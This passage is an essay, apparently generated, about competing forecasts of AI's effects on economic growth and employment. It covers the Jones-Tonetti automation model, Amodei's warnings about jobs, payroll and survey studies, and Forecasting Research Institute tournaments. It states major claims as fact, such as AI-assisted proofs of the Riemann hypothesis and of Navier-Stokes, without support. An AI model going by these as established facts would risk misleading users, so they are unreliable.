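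To estimate how automation spreads, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge the share of each task that machines did in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs, and that most productivity growth since 1950 came from moving tasks from people to machines. If ChatGPT's estimated rate of automation was twice the true rate, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the historical result is fragile.

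They then simulated two futures. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential task. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer useful by that point. In a newer run, in slides for a talk by Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the faster scenario reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040.

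The fast case begins in 2020 with income per person growing more than 4% a year, about twice the actual rate since then. The slow case fits the present much better, but it was calibrated to a period without capable AI. Jones regards the two cases as extremes, and believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

The history of computing is the best evidence for bottlenecks. Computers have become about 100 million times as powerful since the early 1970s, but information technology's share of the economy has stayed at roughly 3 to 4.5% since the mid-1980s, because prices fell about as fast as use grew. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's argument, adds that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that neither electricity nor computers changed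 that rate for long. Jones admits that these inventions may instead have kept growth from slowing.

Critics accept that bottlenecks exist but doubt they will last so long. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) points out that in the model new ideas improve all tasks together, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at their bottlenecks. The model also has no separate stock of digital workers that could grow much faster than the population, and it does not let AI research speed itself up more than other research. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

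The disagreement is therefore about how long some essential work will still require people. In driverless cars and radiology, a few cases and duties that had not been automated kept people employed for a decade, which supports Jones and Tonetti. But a bottleneck that delays growth for ten or twenty years is not a permanent limit, and in their model growth becomes explosive once the last bottleneck disappears.

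### Amodei's warning about jobs

Few growth forecasters said much about employment. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could substitute for 7% of American jobs and assist in another 63%. It also counted 300 million full-time jobs worldwide as exposed to automation. Like the 47% estimate of 2013, these were estimates of what machines might do, and Goldman Sachs gave no date for any job losses.

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" and warned of a lasting underclass of people with very low wages or no work.

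In May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful, Lichtenberg reported. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, people will do the other 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal. For all of them to keep their jobs, customers would have to buy ten times as much. If customers bought only twice as much, employers would need only a fifth of the workers. In June Amodei returned to the warning, suggesting that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

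It is too early to judge the unemployment forecast. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, slightly lower than when Amodei first made the forecast, although employers had almost stopped adding jobs, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). For the rate to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 10 million, or roughly 250,000 a month. That is possible, since the rate rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years during the recession of 2007–2009. A recession could also push unemployment to 10% for reasons unrelated to AI. The claim about entry-level jobs will be harder to judge, because no official statistics count them.

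### What the employment data show

In July 2026, after 18 months of research inside Anthropic, the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reported that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people and that employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. Because these national figures might not reflect problems in particular jobs, he also compared occupations. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate than among other workers.

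McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. No occupation in the US government's database consisted entirely of tasks Claude could handle, and people who knew more about a subject got better results from it. His forecast that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment covers only the year to July 2027, so a rise in 2029 would not contradict it.

The unemployment rate can also leave out the people Amodei was most worried about. A graduate who cannot find a first job in programming may work in a shop or stay at university, and is not counted as unemployed in either case. Studies of young workers have therefore measured employment in particular occupations.

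*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that, after late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people used AI mainly to automate tasks, rather than to get help with them. The researchers compared occupations within the same firm, which removed the effect of anything that hit the whole company, such as a loss of customers.

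For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots, and matched the answers to official records of pay and hours. By the end of 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to either. Workers who used one saved only about 3% of their working time.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, whereas the American one found losses only among people starting their careers. The Danish study also covered an earlier period, in a country with different labour laws. But the decline in the American study began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised around it. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during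 the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm cannot fully remove the effect of these conditions if those companies cut junior programmers more than other staff.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a newer study by McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff, may reconcile the findings. They also found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers, but young people seemed to be entering exposed occupations about 14% less often than before ChatGPT, a difference that was barely statistically significant. If the estimate is right, employers have responded to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, which would have little effect on existing staff or the national unemployment rate.

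Amodei was therefore probably right that beginners in office jobs would be affected first. But the measured decline is about a quarter of the one he warned of, it applies to a narrower group, and AI may have caused only part of it. Economists who looked only at total employment would have missed this decline. Applying the bottleneck argument to individual jobs, Jones argues in slides that automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise the worker's pay, as it may have for radiologists, but automating all of them lowers it. Many beginners do the simplest tasks of a profession, so they are closer than their older colleagues to having all their tasks automated.

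### Open deadlines and the economists' letter

Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030 and Acemoglu's until about 2034. Even then, the low forecasts will be difficult to confirm. Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year is smaller than an ordinary revision to the productivity statistics, so no one could detect it in the national data. A large error would show up in the data, because an extra point of growth a year for a decade would raise output by about 10%. In March 2026 the economist Alex Imas updated his running review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, to say that revised national figures were beginning to show gains from AI, though other economists attribute little of the recent growth to it.

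Economists have begun to take the possibility of larger economic effects from AI more seriously. In July 2026 Stanford's digital economy lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, published a four-sentence open letter. It stated that AI might become "radically more powerful" within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It named large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity, and urged leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. The signers included many leading economists, as well as AI researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026).

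The letter contains no probabilities, so someone who puts the chance of mass unemployment at 5% could sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 50%. Economists' central forecasts have moved much less. In every group that Karger and colleagues surveyed, including AI company employees, the median respondent expected annual growth of only about 2.5%. Still, the leading economists of the 1960s mostly signed statements explaining why automation would not cause lasting unemployment, while by 2026 many of the best-known economists were willing to say publicly that it might.

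## Surveys and tournaments that compare the groups on AI

The open letter that leading economists signed in July 2026 contained no probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, has been collecting them since 2022. It ran a tournament that year, started a three-year panel of experts in 2025, and finished a survey on AI and the American economy in February 2026. Everyone in a survey answers the same questions, so the results allow a fairer comparison than newspaper interviews do. In these results, technologists and economists differ much less than they appear to in public debate.

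### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

Karger and colleagues based their March 2026 results on 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies, and the rest studied AI policy. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, in this case mostly about world politics. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Even so, only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished it, and two of the 69 economists came from a list of famous ones. The results therefore describe ordinary specialists better than Nobel laureates or heads of AI companies.

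Respondents forecast each outcome outright, and then on the assumption that AI progress up to the end of 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

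On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%. AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a 62% chance, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

The table shows each group's median forecasts. The first figure in each cell is the unconditional forecast, and the second is the forecast if progress is rapid. Growth is the yearly average for the five years up to the date.

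| Group | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 61% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 61% / 60% | 60% / 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 62% / 59% | 58% / 55% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 62% / 61% | 60% / 58% |

No group's median forecast comes close to explosive growth, even if machines outperform people at most work. The economists still predicted faster growth than most official forecasters did. Eight of the nine government, bank and consultancy forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–2029 put growth at about 2%.

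Labour force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progressed slowly, mainly because the population is ageing, and to 55% if AI progressed rapidly. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million lost jobs. Yet the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid case, while the AI experts expected 8%. The economists thought most people who lost jobs to AI would stop looking for work.

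The medians also don't show how unsure the economists were. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for annual growth in 2050 and 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. Participation of 45.5% would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

Economists explained their modest unconditional forecasts mainly by slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to Karger and colleagues, the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that outweighed these obstacles. The survey may have encouraged cautious forecasts, because its online form prominently displayed historical data beside each question.

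### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The groups' median forecasts of growth to 2030 differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Among economists alone, the middle half of forecasts runs from 2.0% to 3.0%. A respondent's profession is therefore a poor predictor of their forecast.

Cunningham had concluded from his collection of published forecasts that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists and AI company leaders would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested the idea by pooling the economists' forecasts and dividing the variance, a measure of how spread out they were, into four parts. For growth to 2030 the shares were:

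- **78.7%** from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- **16.1%** from differences between economists about growth within the same scenario.
- **4.9%** from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
- **0.3%** from differences between economists about how likely the scenarios are.

Only 16.1% and 0.3% reflect disagreement between people, almost all of it about what AI would do to the economy. The pattern is stronger for participation in 2050, where the shares are 39.7% and 0.2%.

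These figures from 69 economists are good evidence about economists, but they do not refute Cunningham, who was comparing economists with AI company leaders. The last share was also almost certain to be small. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, the difference between those two probabilities changes a forecast by only 0.13 points. Disagreement about capability can have a large effect on forecasts only among people who think capable AI would change the economy a lot.

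Karger and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different AI systems, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Some AI company leaders also expect systems well beyond the rapid scenario, and the survey didn't ask about those.

### How probability and effect combine

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of belief interact. It treats the economists' medians for 2050 as if they were averages, which is not exactly right but is close enough for an illustration. If rapid progress has a 14% chance and brings growth of 3.5%, and the overall forecast is 2.5%, then growth in the other cases, *x*, must satisfy

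0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × *x* = 2.5

This gives *x* of about 2.3%. The next table keeps that figure and changes the other two.

| Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 14% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 11.2% |

An economist who becomes much more confident that AI will progress rapidly, but still thinks this would bring growth of 3.5%, raises their overall growth forecast by less than half a percentage point. Even if they were certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise only to 3.5%. Someone who expects the same progress to bring 20% growth raises their forecast by about 1.8 percentage points for every ten points of probability they add. News of an AI breakthrough can therefore change one person's forecast a lot and another's very little, even though both believe the news and reason consistently.

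The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but the growth forecasts are for 2045–2049, which complicates the comparison. Even if progress is slow until 2030, AI might become extremely capable by the late 2040s, so a respondent could reasonably forecast similar growth under every scenario.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was about the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, which is about five times its usual rate but short of explosive growth. At the start, the median AI expert put the chance at 25% and the median superforecaster at 5%, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

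To encourage the two sides to learn from each other, the organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning well and for predicting what the other group would say, which required understanding its best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views on the main risks. On the growth question, the AI experts stayed at 25% while the superforecasters fell from 5% to 2.5%, so the gap grew from fivefold to tenfold.

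Participants had faced dozens of questions and may have spent too little time on AI, so the organisers recruited 22 people with opposing views for a follow-up study of AI's risk to humanity. Each spent between 20 and 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments in terms that side accepted. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The tournament's organisers chose superforecasters for their accuracy, regardless of training, so the tournament does not measure how well economists predict. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters made unconditional forecasts similar to economists', but expected somewhat more growth than economists did if AI progress was rapid. The tournament is better evidence about how generalists and specialists argue than about technologists and economists.

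### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
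| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists did clearly better, though they also thought each result less likely than not. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent tests. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would have been wrong on all four.

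Specialists were also more optimistic than superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median specialist forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 60 times too high, and the median superforecaster's was 32 times too high. People who expect fast progress in general would have done well on AI and badly on hydrogen, so the AI results do not prove that specialists have better judgement about technology.

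Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians still did not beat extending the current trend.

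The scoring cannot settle the argument about growth, because the questions covered technical progress, weapons and energy, and none of the published results concerned national output or employment. The organisers also found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views about long-term risks. Some economic questions, including labour force participation in rich countries, are due to be resolved in 2030.

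### The expert panel since 2025

The same institute set up *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) to question computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters every month for three years. Asking the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their minds as evidence arrives.

Most of the panel's deadlines are still years away, but one of the events it forecast has already happened. Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030, and 60% by 2040, that AI would solve or greatly help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about a year after the panel published its first results. If the 20% is spread evenly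 over the years to 2030, the chance for that first year was about 4%. One unlikely event does not prove a forecast wrong, but this miss is in the same direction as the AI misses of 2022.

The panel has also asked when AI will overtake superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, the company that represents many of them, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the published summary of the answers in February 2026 left out important qualifications. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July that AI systems had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that such systems could not compete with the best human forecasters. The panel's question is still open because the institute did not announce that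 AI had pulled ahead.

Karger and colleagues found that panel members questioned in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress more likely than respondents to the 2026 survey had, yet made very similar economic forecasts. Given the earlier calculation, one would expect this from people who think even very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth. The two samples contained different people, so the comparison does not prove that anyone changed their mind. Asking the same people again is a better test, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the panel had answered one question from its first survey again.

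### Weak arguments and different starting beliefs

Asterisk's essay argues that nobody persuades anybody because the arguments on both sides are weak. Its author, who doubts that AI will cause explosive growth, gives the example of Jones and Tonetti's model, which can produce either ordinary or explosive growth. Readers can accept the mathematics and still choose the assumptions they already found plausible.

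The essay relies on Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If an argument is twice as likely to come up in a world heading for very fast growth as in one that is not, it should move the AI expert from 25% to 40% but the superforecaster only from 5% to 9.5%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are now further apart in percentage points. Evidence 1,000 times as likely in such a world would move them to 99.7% and 98%, and they would nearly agree.

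By this account, people's starting beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI. Part of that evidence is the history of economic growth, which can support either side. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate Asterisk published in 2023, the more sceptical speaker accepted that past accelerations were a good reason to think another was possible, but pointed out that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution had not produced explosive growth.

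The author admits that the explanation is partly circular, because one could call any unpersuasive argument weak. But it implies that stronger evidence should change minds, and evidence about AI capabilities seems to have done so. Moll and Imas, for example, link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium Prize problems, as evidence that an explosion in capabilities has begun. They still think growth of 4 to 5% a year is more reasonable to expect than 10%, because they doubt that all the economic conditions for faster growth will hold. The explanation does not account for the superforecasters halving their estimate during the tournament, since weak arguments should have left it roughly unchanged. The superforecasters may have found reassurance in one another's doubts.

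AI Frontiers takes a more optimistic view of whether evidence can narrow the gap, which it traces to three assumptions with consequences people can already check. If that is right, the disagreement should shrink over the next few years, even if neither side wins the debate.

### Commercial incentives

AI companies need investors to believe that their products will transform the economy. In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, May thinks the people who run these companies are probably sincere but have come to believe their own publicity. May adds that incentives also mislead critics, because writers and academics whose livelihoods AI threatens may accept poor arguments against it.

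The median AI company employee in the 2026 survey expected growth of about 2.5% to 2030, the same as the median economist. The researchers picked these employees at random from research and engineering staff, and many presumably owned shares in their employers. If money were the main cause of the differences between the groups' forecasts, they should have forecast much faster growth than everyone else.

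Incentives may do more to explain who speaks in public. Moll and Imas collected some of the boldest statements. Amodei has suggested economic growth of 10 to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read essay on AI, has suggested 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for the economy to double during the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100% a year. Journalists and investors pay more attention to such figures than to a colleague's forecast of 2.5%.

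Some people without an obvious financial motive also take very fast change seriously. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, says they include pioneers of AI research and people with impressive forecasting records. Their support is hard to dismiss as salesmanship, though it does not make the view right.

### Professional habits

Each profession also accuses the other of narrow thinking. Moll and Imas suspect that technologists extrapolate from their immediate surroundings. A programmer who has seen AI take over most of the coding in one office may assume that hospitals, building sites and restaurants will soon change as fast. They add that some people may expect explosive growth because they find the mathematics of growth theory elegant, and economists are at least as susceptible to this.

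Critics say economists treat every machine as a tool that makes workers more productive, because most earlier machines were. An economist commenting on the forum post *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* agreed, and said colleagues were less able than other people to imagine what very advanced AI could do. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*, calls today's mostly young technologists too optimistic and accuses mainstream economists of "tunnel vision". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* argues that economists regard bottlenecks as serious limits on growth, while AI researchers mostly do not.

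These are impressions, but the 2026 survey allows a rough check. When everyone assumed the same rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast economic growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s and the median AI expert forecast 5.3%. Over ten years, the first rate makes an economy 41% larger and the second 68%. The median superforecaster, who was not selected for training in either field, forecast 4.0%. Professional habits could therefore account for a difference of nearly two percentage points, much less than the gap between the typical economist and the boldest technologists. Economists with the same training also disagree with one another. For growth to 2030 with rapid progress, a quarter of them forecast 2.9% or less and another quarter 4.5% or more.
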